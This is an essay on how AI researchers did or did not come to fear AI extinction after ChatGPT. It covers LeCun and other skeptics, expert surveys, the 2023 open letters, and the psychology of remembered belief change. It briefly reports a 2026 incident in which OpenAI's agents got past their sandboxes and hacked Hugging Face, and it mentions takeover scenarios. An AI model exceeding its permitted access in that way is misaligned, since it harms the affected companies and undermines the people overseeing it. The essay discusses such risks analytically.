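Most AI researchers who tried ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not start warning about extinction or look for work in AI safety. Hinton, Bengio and the others drew attention because they changed their minds, so their cases don't show how often the models had that effect. Some researchers who stayed calm were as distinguished as those who became alarmed. Surveys from before and after ChatGPT give a rough picture of what other researchers thought.

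### Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Around the time Hinton left Google, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that intelligent machines would bring "a new renaissance for humanity", according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. His view has hardly changed since then, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

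LeCun thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world, and he doubts that text alone contains enough information about how things behave. He calls the models a dead end, and he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene and how a given action would change it, so a system with one can compare actions before taking any.

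In his talks he often compares a language model with a small child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much data as all the text that a large language model trains on. The figure has the same weakness as Hinton's figure for what copies of a network exchange, because most of the bytes are redundant. What a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as what it saw the moment before. Still, children do learn from watching how cups tip over and balls roll, which people seldom bother to write down.

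In 2023 LeCun also argued that mistakes must pile up in long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of sending the answer wrong, and that the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never is. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover from mistakes has held up poorly. A model can detect a wrong step and go back, and one that writes software can run the program and read the error message. Language models now often finish programming tasks that run to many thousands of tokens, which would be close to impossible if they couldn't correct mistakes.

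LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, covered by iNews24, he said that in other fields AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said today's systems were not clever enough to control humanity. He also expected gradual progress in many fields, so that no superhuman AI would appear all at once.

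Bengio agrees that language models may lack something important, but he worries that someone will soon work out how to add it, which LeCun is trying to do at his company. If the company succeeds, LeCun will no longer be able to cite the limits of today's models as a reason for calm, and his case will depend on his other claim, that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate.

Yann LeCun told MIT Technology Review that even among people, the smartest are not the most dominant, and that politics and business offer plenty of examples. In a 2019 article, he and Tony Zador had argued that humans evolved the urge to dominate because their ancestors competed for survival and status. They concluded that machines, which have no such history, will not have the urge unless somebody builds it in.

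This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ambition comes automatically with intelligence, but it does not answer Stuart Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot, which has no ambition. LeCun had dismissed that example in 2019, arguing that nobody would leave out the safeguards.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". That may be true, but it fits badly with what he said in 2019, because agents with no wish to dominate had caused harm and one of the richest AI companies had not built adequate safeguards. LeCun could reply that engineers learn from their failures, and he said in Seoul that with proper standards, developing AI would be safer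 than building a jet. But people can learn from a failure only if they survive it, so his position depends heavily on progress being gradual.

### Andrew Ng, Sara Hooker and Michael I. Jordan

Years before ChatGPT, Andrew Ng compared fear of AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and he did not change his mind either. His view of the models was closer to Hinton's than LeCun's was. After a recorded conversation with Hinton in June 2023, Ng reported that they both thought language models understood something of the world. But he could not see how such systems would lead to extinction. He expected AI to help with pandemics and climate change, so he thought slowing it down would make humanity less safe.

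Ng also said that he couldn't prove AI won't kill us, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead hostile aliens here. He is right that nobody can prove either, but several companies openly intend to build machines more capable than people, and nobody is spending billions of dollars to attract aliens. Ng suspected that some large companies were using talk of extinction to win rules that would hold back open-source competitors. This might explain why a chief executive would sign a warning, but not why Hinton signed one just after leaving Google.

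Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere for AI, objected to the quality of the discussion of AI risk. In June 2023 she told a panel in Toronto that she had not signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction, partly because it was short enough for someone to recite on stage. Brownell (2023), in *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*, reports that she wanted researchers to get better at explaining the risks and promise of present-day AI to policymakers. Someone who thought extinction quite likely could agree with her that one sentence is a poor basis for policy, but Brownell also counts her among those who think apocalyptic scenarios get too much attention.

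Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who moved from Berkeley to the French research institute Inria, is the most dismissive. He called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Libération (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). In his summary of Hinton's argument, we have worked out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can copy it and combine what the copies learn until we get superintelligence. He said none of these steps was credible. But Hinton thinks that digital networks may learn differently from brains, and engineers already combine what copies learn. Jordan's objection is stronger if he means that combining what copies learn need not lead to runaway growth in intelligence.

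Jordan had already complained in 2019 that the term "artificial intelligence" was misleading. He, LeCun and Ng held much the same opinions before and after ChatGPT, as did David Krueger on the other side of the debate. The models seem to have most affected people like Bengio and Roger Grosse, who had largely accepted the argument for danger but thought it was far off.

### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

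AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine learning researchers shortly before ChatGPT's release and again about a year later. For the first survey, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) replied between June and August 2022. In October 2023 it contacted around 20,000 people who had published in six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the two surveys. In 2023, respondents from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the full group, so the broader sample probably doesn't explain the changes in answers between the surveys.

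Both surveys asked when it would be feasible to build "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A survey in 2016 had used nearly identical questions.

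| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of such AI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of such AI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who gave it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Respondents who wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

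The 50% date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In the previous six years, which included the release of GPT-3, it had moved by only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a slightly different definition and also gave a date of 2060. GPT-3 alarmed Deep Ganguli but barely changed the field's average forecast, much as Gwern complained at the time.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change, and the mean fell back to its 2016 level. So the researchers expected human-level AI considerably sooner but were no more inclined to think that it would end in disaster. The survey measured the two parts of the risk separately, and only the timeline moved in the direction of alarm. For someone in the middle on both questions, the chance that such AI arrives by 2060 and eventually leads to disaster was

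0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5%

in 2022. A year later, the same 2.5% applied to AI arriving by 2047.

Hinton's and Bengio's timelines shortened by much more than the field's average forecast did.

AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% in both years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for 2023 as 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. In 2022 other respondents gave a median of 10% for extinction caused specifically by a failure to control AI. This should be no higher than the 5% for all causes, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the mismatch still shows how rough the estimates are.

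A shorter timeline would have shown most clearly in answers to a question about extinction by a certain date. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction within 100 years, but it had not asked this in 2022, so there is no earlier answer to compare.

By October 2023 the respondents had also had about five months to hear Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. Yet 55% of those who answered the question attributed people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, down only slightly from 59% in 2022. Asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. Most wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but most had already wanted that before ChatGPT.

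### Who answers, and what a 5% chance means

These surveys sampled different people each year, so they can't show how individuals' views changed. If some researchers became much more worried while others became less so, the median could stay the same. A few hundred people who turned to AI safety because of GPT-4 would barely affect the results in a field of tens of thousands.

Critics have also questioned whether the people who reply to the survey are representative. One researcher who had ignored the emailed invitation said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that busy senior people were probably less likely to answer. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations did take part at only 69% of the usual rate, but were about as likely as others to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance (59%, compared with 58% of all respondents).

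People who were already concerned about AI may also have been keener to take part. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were paid. It adds that even those who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or something similar. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot, which may be because thinking about it made them more worried or because they were already worried and so thought about it more.

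The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Their answers depended heavily on wording, which supports his view. Some respondents gave the chance of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. Others gave the year in which the chance would reach certain levels, and their answers put it 17 years away. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

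So neither 2047 nor 5% deserves much trust as a forecast. The change between the surveys is better evidence, because AI Impacts kept the wording the same. The date for automating every occupation also moved closer, from 2164 to 2116.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They thought that asking for probabilities hid the variety of researchers' opinions. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were all more common. When asked about AI overall, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

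O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, counting only the responses in the final analysis. Both figures are lower than the response rates of the AI Impacts surveys.

The 3% is consistent with AI Impacts' median of 5%, because a researcher can think there is a small chance of extinction and still worry more about other problems. The surveys suggest that many AI researchers regard extinction as a real but fairly small possibility, and that few regard it as the main problem.

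Many AI researchers shared LeCun's doubts about language models. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Fewer shared his complete lack of worry about extinction, since only a quarter of respondents to the 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero.

Newer evidence concerns the size of AI's effects more than the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 panel whose median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Someone could agree with that forecast and still expect the effects to be very good.

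### The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

AI researchers disagreed publicly in the spring of 2023 over an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter, dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. By early May it had more than 27,500 signatures, according to AI Business, including those of Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. LeCun said he disagreed with the letter's premise. Ng called the proposed pause a terrible idea, partly because, he said, only governments could make everyone stop.

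Hinton did not sign the letter calling for a pause. AI Business reports that he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. He also dismissed a pause as unrealistic because China would not stop. The second reason was probably more important, because the letter was still collecting signatures after he left Google.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the other document, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May, after Krueger suggested the idea. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" but contains no request to stop anything, so Hinton could sign it without believing a pause would work. His name is first on the list and Bengio's is second.

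Below them are the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies the pause letter had asked to stop. Other signatories include Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and Bill Gates. They could all agree to the sentence because it didn't say how likely extinction is or what to do about it. Krueger signed it and now wants a moratorium, while OpenAI's Sam Altman signed it and went on building more powerful models. A signature shows only that someone takes the risk of extinction seriously enough to say so in public.

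The center said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of experts' concern, meaning that people know a fact and also know that others know it. Suppose ten professors in a department are privately worried about AI, and each expects the others to laugh. All ten keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that nobody else is worried. A public list of names can end this even if it contains no new argument about AI. Krueger described colleagues who hinted at their fears to see how he would react, which suggests that some researchers were in this position.

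The Center for AI Safety soon reported a political effect as well. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* notes that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier, and that a new American research plan now called for work on existential risk. But the White House released that plan a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused the change. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, did respond directly to the statement, writing that the government was looking at the issue "very carefully".

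### How conversions became evidence for others

The same newsletter uses Hinton's change of mind to support the claim that human-level AI may be close. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, goes further and claims "a broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. As evidence, it cites the Statement on AI Risk, a 20% estimate that Bengio gave in 2023, and the 38% of surveyed researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. But the other 62% gave it less than 10%, and the 38% share was down from 48% a year earlier. Bengio is also counted twice, because he signed the Statement.

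Outsiders can reasonably learn something when experts change their minds, but how much depends on whether the experts reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that someone like Hinton is three times as likely to warn about it if it is true as if it is false. Hinton's warning then moves the reader's odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25%. If Bengio's warning is independent and just as informative, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. If Bengio is only repeating Hinton, the reader should stay at 25%. The right figure is probably in between, because their warnings were only partly independent.

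LeCun's calm is also evidence. If someone like him is three times as likely to stay calm when the danger is not serious as when it is, his calm would bring a reader's estimate of the chance of serious danger from 50% back to 25%. Newspapers have little reason to report that a scientist hasn't changed his mind, so the public tends to hear more about experts who have. The surveys are useful partly because they include people who never made the news.

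Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote in a widely shared post that employees at these companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists estimates that other safety researchers gave in public. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

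These figures are far above the surveys' median of 5%. The three researchers know recent systems well and may have seen things that the 2023 respondents had not. But many people work on safety because they were already worried, and who volunteers an opinion can greatly affect the average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%.

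Jordan told Cerf that young employees who resign in this way are putting on a moral performance and already have their stock options. This criticism is about motives, and Coxon could be right whatever the motive. Coxon's main claim was about what colleagues believe, which an anonymous survey of the companies' staff could check.

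## How these accounts differ from conversions by argument

Jaan Tallinn accepted the case for AI risk and began telling other people about it before any AI system could write a coherent page. He credits the people who explained the problem to him. People who changed their minds after GPT-3, ChatGPT or GPT-4 credit the model instead, although most of them had heard the same case years earlier.

| | Had already met | What changed | How long it took | Emotion reported | What they did next |
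|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | Arguments about AI takeover, online | Timeline | An afternoon in 2012 | Alarm | Joined Bengio's laboratory |
| Carlsmith | The same arguments, from 2013 | Judgment of the danger, then his feelings about it | About ten years | Very little, then dread | Stayed in the field |
| Ganguli | Not recorded | What he expected models to do | A night in 2020 | Worry | Joined Anthropic |
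| Aaronson | Yudkowsky's warnings, from about 2005 | Timeline, and whether he could do anything useful | Two years after GPT-3 | Surprise and some hope | Took leave to work at OpenAI |
| Hinton | The control problem, which he described in 2015 | Opinion of how machines learn, and timeline | A few months | Fear and lost sleep | Left Google to give warnings |
| Bengio | Krueger's emails, then Russell's book | Timeline | A winter, after eight years of argument | Distress | Moved his research to safety |
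| Hofstadter | Symposia he organised in 1999 and 2000 | Timeline, and what simple networks could do | About 25 years | Terror and depression | Carried on with his art |
| Irpan | Effective altruist arguments, from about 2015 | The early end of his timeline | About nine years | Mild concern | Joined a safety team |

Deep Ganguli is the only one with no recorded exposure to the arguments, and he may well have come across them at Stanford. Most of the others had known them for years before turning to AI safety. Scott Aaronson had known them for about 17 years when he agreed to join OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio had debated them with David Krueger about eight years before ChatGPT.

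In these accounts, researchers most often changed their timelines for advanced AI. Arguments did more to change people's judgment of the danger. Stuart Russell's book, for example, persuaded Bengio that making AI safe was hard. But arguments could change timelines too, as when Alex Irpan shortened his by several years after reading an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Ties to the effective altruist and rationalist communities vary widely. Joe Carlsmith worked inside them, Irpan had been a supporter, and Aaronson knew the rationalists' case but kept his distance. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter built their careers elsewhere, but at least Bengio received rationalist material years before ChatGPT, despite having no ties to the rationalists. *Diary of a Doomer* reprints the email that started the argument in his laboratory. In it, Krueger sent his colleagues a link to a collection of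 interviews about AI risk on the LessWrong wiki and pointed out that it included established researchers whose names he recognised.

The researchers also feared different things. Hinton and Carlsmith worry mainly about losing control of systems more capable than people. Bengio shares that worry and also fears that someone would release such a system on purpose. Krueger expects competition to make people reckless. Hofstadter dreads humanity being eclipsed, which could happen without any accident or malice, and Ganguli spoke of immeasurable changes to society. Slowing the competition between companies would help with Krueger's worry but do little about Hofstadter's.

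Strong emotion did not predict a change of work. Irpan was fairly calm when he changed teams, and Hofstadter kept playing the piano despite being terrified. Carlsmith had worked on the problem for years before it frightened him. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he distinguishes believing something from realising it. For example, everyone believes that they will die, but many people realise it only when a doctor shows them the scans and says they have months to live. He also cites Katja Grace, the first author of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, who thinks AI risk is abstract only in the way that the Second World War was abstract in 1935.

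If Carlsmith is right, a new model can frighten people without adding to what they already believed. That seems to describe his own case. It fits Hinton and Bengio less well, because the models also gave them a rough idea of when advanced AI might arrive.

### Why people credit whatever came last

Bengio summed up his change of mind as one plus one equals two. Russell's book gave him the first half in 2019 and ChatGPT gave him the second, yet most retellings begin with ChatGPT. Some arithmetic shows why this is natural. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of human-level AI within twenty years, and a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Their estimate of the overall risk is 0.1%. A good argument raises the second figure to 20%, which brings the estimate to 2%. An impressive model then raises the first figure to 60%, which brings the estimate to 12%, a larger increase than the argument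 produced.

| Order | Risk at the start | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument, then model | 0.1% | 2% | 12% |
| Model, then argument | 0.1% | 0.6% | 12% |

Someone who meets the argument first raises their estimate of the risk by about 2 percentage points, then by 10 more when the model appears, and will probably say that the model changed their mind. Someone who sees the model first raises their estimate by half a point, then by more than 11 after meeting the argument, and will probably say that the argument changed their mind. Both are honest, and both have learned the same two things. In this example the argument multiplies the estimate by 20 and the model by only 6, whichever comes first, so the person who credits the model overlooks the larger factor.

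The accounts fit this pattern fairly well. Hinton, Bengio and Aaronson already knew the argument and named the models as their reason for turning to AI safety. Krueger had read the argument before 2012, and his turning point was a demonstration of a network that wrote text. People who entered the field after 2022 tended to encounter the models before the argument. ChatGPT was already famous when Ziyue Wang read about existential risk and when Jim Chapman discussed it with his son, and they give most of the credit to the reading and the conversations.

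Two of the cases are harder to classify. Carlsmith already had the argument and a fairly short timeline, and in 2023 the models mostly changed how he felt. Hinton's surprise at the models, which began when one explained a joke, led him to an argument about why digital networks might learn better than brains. He then used it to persuade other people, so anyone convinced by his talk about identical copies was converted by argument.

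Some differences between the two groups remain. Tallinn and Carlsmith were willing to give time or money to a problem about systems that did not exist, and most of the others were not. Both men also came from outside AI research, so they had no career in the field to protect, but they also had less technical knowledge with which to resist the argument. Bengio had reasons to think that bigger networks would not be enough, and the danger did not seem near to him until he saw those reasons fail.

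The two kinds of convert should also respond differently if AI progress stalls. Irpan, who moved partly because progress had sped up, said he would reconsider his move in that case. Tallinn would have less reason to relax, since he was already worried when there had been hardly any progress, and could treat a stall as extra time to solve the problem.

### Stories told from the ending

Nearly everything known about these changes of mind comes from the researchers' own accounts, usually given afterwards. Sociologists of religion have faced the same difficulty with religious conversions for decades, and their work is useful here because it shows how people tell such stories. The comparison does not imply that worry about AI is a faith.

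Warburg points out in *Theorising conversion* that outside observers rarely record a religious conversion as it happens, so researchers mostly have to ask converts about it later. She repeats fellow sociologist James Beckford's warning against trusting those accounts uncritically. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) studied converts to a Buddhist movement and concluded that how they talked and reasoned set them apart more than what they believed or which institution they had joined. Part of this was "biographical reconstruction", in which converts dropped some pieces of their past, reinterpreted others, and joined the rest together in ways that would not have occurred to them before.

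A researcher who uses a convert's story to explain the conversion faces a problem, because the conversion produced the point of view from which the convert tells the story. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, approaches this problem through the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's theory of narrative. A story needs something to go wrong near the beginning, and it often has a moment of recognition, when an ending that nobody could have foreseen suddenly looks inevitable. People don't know how things will turn out while they are living through them, so they can only arrange the events into a plot once they have reached some kind of ending.

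McKinnon applies this to a well-known 1965 theory by the sociologists Lofland and Stark, who based it on converts to the Unification Church. They concluded that future converts had felt tension more acutely, and for longer, than most people do. But anyone who explains how they were saved has to say what they were saved from, so we cannot tell from the converts' stories alone whether they had been unhappier than their neighbours, or about as unhappy and gave it more weight later.

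The AI accounts contain both elements, a sudden change and something that had gone wrong. Hinton "suddenly switched", Ganguli spent a night with the GPT-3 paper, and Krueger made up his mind in an afternoon. What had gone wrong is usually the teller's own earlier blindness. In an August 2023 essay, Bengio calls himself "wrong and short-sighted" for having ignored, through most of his career, that science can be used for harm. That may be true of his early decades, but by 2016 he was already telling an interviewer that he worried about military uses of AI, so he had stopped ignoring the potential for harm well before ChatGPT.

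People who say they never changed their minds also rework their past. McKinnon notes that everyone does this throughout life, and that converts only do it more sharply. He also thinks that people who leave a faith tell stories that are no more or less true than those of people who stay. Krueger's memory of having been right all along therefore needs as much checking as Bengio's memory of having been wrong. The same would apply to a sceptic's memory of never having had a doubt.

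### How people remember a belief they have given up

Psychologists can test such memories by asking people what they believe, changing their minds, and then asking what they used to believe. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked 128 American students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and the students answered on a nine-point scale. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a text arguing for one side, gave their view again, and tried to remember their original answer.

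Wolfe and Williams converted the scores so that 1 meant complete confidence in the student's original side and 5 meant being unsure. Among students whose text contradicted them, the averages were:

- original belief: 2.23
- belief after reading: 4.02
- original belief as they remembered it: 3.58

They had moved by 1.79 points but remembered moving by only 0.44, about a quarter of the distance. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same fraction.

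Some of this error would have appeared even if no one had changed sides, because the students had qualified for the study by giving fairly extreme answers, and people who do that tend to give milder ones later. But students who read a text that agreed with them misremembered their original answer by only 0.42 points, compared with 1.35 for those who read a text that contradicted them. Remembering the text well did not help either group recall their old views more accurately. Similarly, an expert who understands why GPT-4 was impressive may be no better than anyone else at recalling what they expected before its release.

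An older experiment, which Wolfe and Williams summarise, is closer to how people change their minds in ordinary life. In 1973 Goethals and Reckman had high-school students discuss bussing for racial integration in groups that all held the same view, except for one planted member who argued hard for the opposite. The students shifted towards that member's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to what they had first said.

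People similarly misremember how much risk they saw. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from the past?*, surveyed people in Germany during the first year of the Covid pandemic and again at the end of 2022, when they also asked them to recall their first answers. Vaccinated people tended to remember seeing more risk than they had reported at the time, and unvaccinated people less. The errors were largest among people who considered their vaccination status an important part of their identity. In a follow-up study, paying people for accurate answers reduced the bias, so forgetting alone did not explain it.

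If AI researchers are like these Germans, those who now see themselves as worried will remember worrying earlier and more than they did, and sceptics will remember being calmer than they were. According to a theory that the psychologist Michael Ross published in 1989, people reconstruct an old attitude by starting from their present one and considering whether they are likely to have changed. People who assume they have been consistent will therefore remember the past as too much like the present, but those who think of themselves as converts might exaggerate how much they changed.

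*Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* reports an error of this second kind. A week after the 2024 American presidential election, Kamala Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about the result than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. One explanation is that the false memory makes present feelings easier to understand, because a loss hurts more if you expected to win. Hinton may have made the same kind of error when he recently recalled that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to outgrow us, since he sounded much gloomier in 2015.

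Some people exaggerate the change and others play it down, so no single correction works for all these accounts. The effect of payment is more encouraging, because it suggests that people can do better when they have a reason to try. An interviewer who brings someone's old forecasts may get a more accurate story than one who only asks what happened.

### What emails, talks and interviews can correct

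AI researchers are easier to study than most religious converts because they publish, lecture and write emails as part of their work. Krueger's email to Bengio's laboratory, for example, is more cheerful than *Diary of a Doomer*, the memoir in which he reprints it. In the memoir, he recalls that virtually everyone he spoke to mocked him or called him crazy. In the email, he told his colleagues that research on the risks of very advanced AI was fast becoming a reputable field, "and rightfully so". He may have said that to win them over, and a subject can gain respect in some places while people still laugh at it in others. He also mentions progress in the memoir, but calls it slow and excruciating, and he admits that he doesn't remember some of the early conversations well.

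Dated interviews can also help check quotations. Bengio denied having told the BBC or anyone else that he felt "lost" over his life's work. On the day of the BBC headline, Fortune (2023) also quoted him using the word "lost", but about the direction AI was taking. Fortune drew on the same BBC interview, so its article is not independent evidence, but it suggests that Bengio may have used the word and the headline may have attached it to the wrong thing.

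Bengio's story has also changed in the retelling. In April 2026 the World Economic Forum (2026) described his change of mind as "less of an intellectual lightbulb moment than an emotional one", centred on his realisation that his one-year-old grandchild would be only 21 in twenty years. The child did turn one around the end of 2022, but Bengio's August 2023 account also included a winter of slowly changing his opinion of ChatGPT. Since then, he or the people who write about him have shortened the account of that gradual change and kept the realisation about his grandchild.

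The changes of mind with the most written evidence often look the most gradual. Bengio was still writing that scaling would not be enough a month after ChatGPT came out, Irpan's published forecasts moved a few years at a time, and Melanie Mitchell had recorded Hofstadter's terror nearly a decade before his best-known interview. Ganguli's account of changing his mind in a single night, however, rests on what he told a journalist five years later. Sudden accounts can still be accurate, since Hinton's public forecasts did change within a few months.

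Old documents have their own faults. They record only what people were willing to say at the time, and Hinton and Irpan both worked at Google when they made some of their calmest remarks. A talk can be out of date by the time it is given. Hinton presented his ideas about mortal computation just after ChatGPT's release, but he had probably prepared most of the talk before it. People also choose which documents to publish. Krueger published his own opening email but none of Bengio's 11 replies.

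### People who left no account

A researcher who spent a bad week with GPT-4 in March 2023 and then went back to work on image compression had no reason to write about it. Hofstadter did not change his work either, but he was famous enough for people to ask how he felt, unlike most researchers who were shocked and did nothing. Published accounts could therefore greatly overstate how often shock led to a new job. Suppose that ChatGPT shocked 1,000 researchers and 50 of them changed jobs. If 20 of those 50 published an account, and only 10 of the other 950 did, then two-thirds of the published accounts would end in a new job, even though only 5% of the shocked researchers changed jobs.

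People whose alarm faded are even harder to find. Carlsmith describes how this could happen. Someone dreads a future in which machines can plan or pass a programming interview, but when that future arrives, their daily life is much the same and the machines seem too ordinary to be what they feared. People also get used to new technology quickly. Carlsmith thinks fading fear can be a sensible response, since a person may look at the real thing and find it less dangerous than they imagined.

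Sociologists can look for people who have left a religious group because those people were once members. A researcher who was frightened in March and fine by June may be harder to find, since they may never have joined a group, signed a letter or told a colleague. Bengio is not a good example of fear that faded, because although he has become more hopeful about a solution since 2023, he kept working full-time on the danger.

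Accounts of conversion by argument also mostly leave out people who were not persuaded. *Superintelligence* sold very well for such a dry book, but readers who found it unconvincing and forgot about it seldom wrote essays saying so. The available accounts therefore cannot show whether arguments or working systems persuade a larger share of the people who encounter them.

A study like the German one could do this by asking the same researchers about their timelines and fears before a major release, a month after it and again two years later, and by including everyone who had nothing to report. The AI Impacts surveys before and after ChatGPT did not track the same people.

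## Whether it was reasonable to wait for the evidence

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Scott Aaronson all knew the argument for AI risk years before a language model prompted them to turn to AI safety. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, published two months after GPT-4, Carlsmith argued that if you can already tell that a better model will make you more worried, you should worry more now. He thinks that people who knew the argument early often failed to do this, and that he did too.

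### Today's credence and tomorrow's

The argument rests on a rule about how a rational person's credences change. People sometimes take the rule to mean that you should never be able to predict which way you will change your mind, but Carlsmith shows that this is wrong. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will tell you. You can be 99% sure that your credence is about to rise to 100%. There is also a 1% chance that it will drop to zero, so the average is 99%, which is where you started. More generally,

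credence today = Σ (chance of each future credence) × (that future credence)

In *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, Pruss (2015) notes that the principle holds for anyone who is certain of staying rational. Such a person's credences behave over time like a gambler's money in a fair game, which can go up or down but has no expected gain.

Carlsmith applied the rule to GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your credence today should then be

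0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone who consults only their present feelings might put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Someone more careful might guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise their estimate to 20%, which gives 18% today. But if it would really raise their estimate to 50%, a bookmaker could exploit them. The bookmaker asks them to promise that, if GPT-6 turns out scary, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. They agree because they expect to value the ticket at $20 by then. When a scary GPT-6 arrives, they value the ticket at $50 but must sell it for $30. Nobody could collect on this bet, but it shows that their beliefs before and after GPT-6 are inconsistent.

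### How much more worried anyone can expect to become

The averaging rule also sets a limit. Let c be your credence today and q the chance that it will ever reach k times c. Imagine that you write down your credence at the moment it first reaches that level or, if it never does, at the end of your life. The average of what you might write must equal c. With probability q you write at least kc, and otherwise you write at least zero, so

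c ≥ q × kc, and therefore q ≤ 1/k

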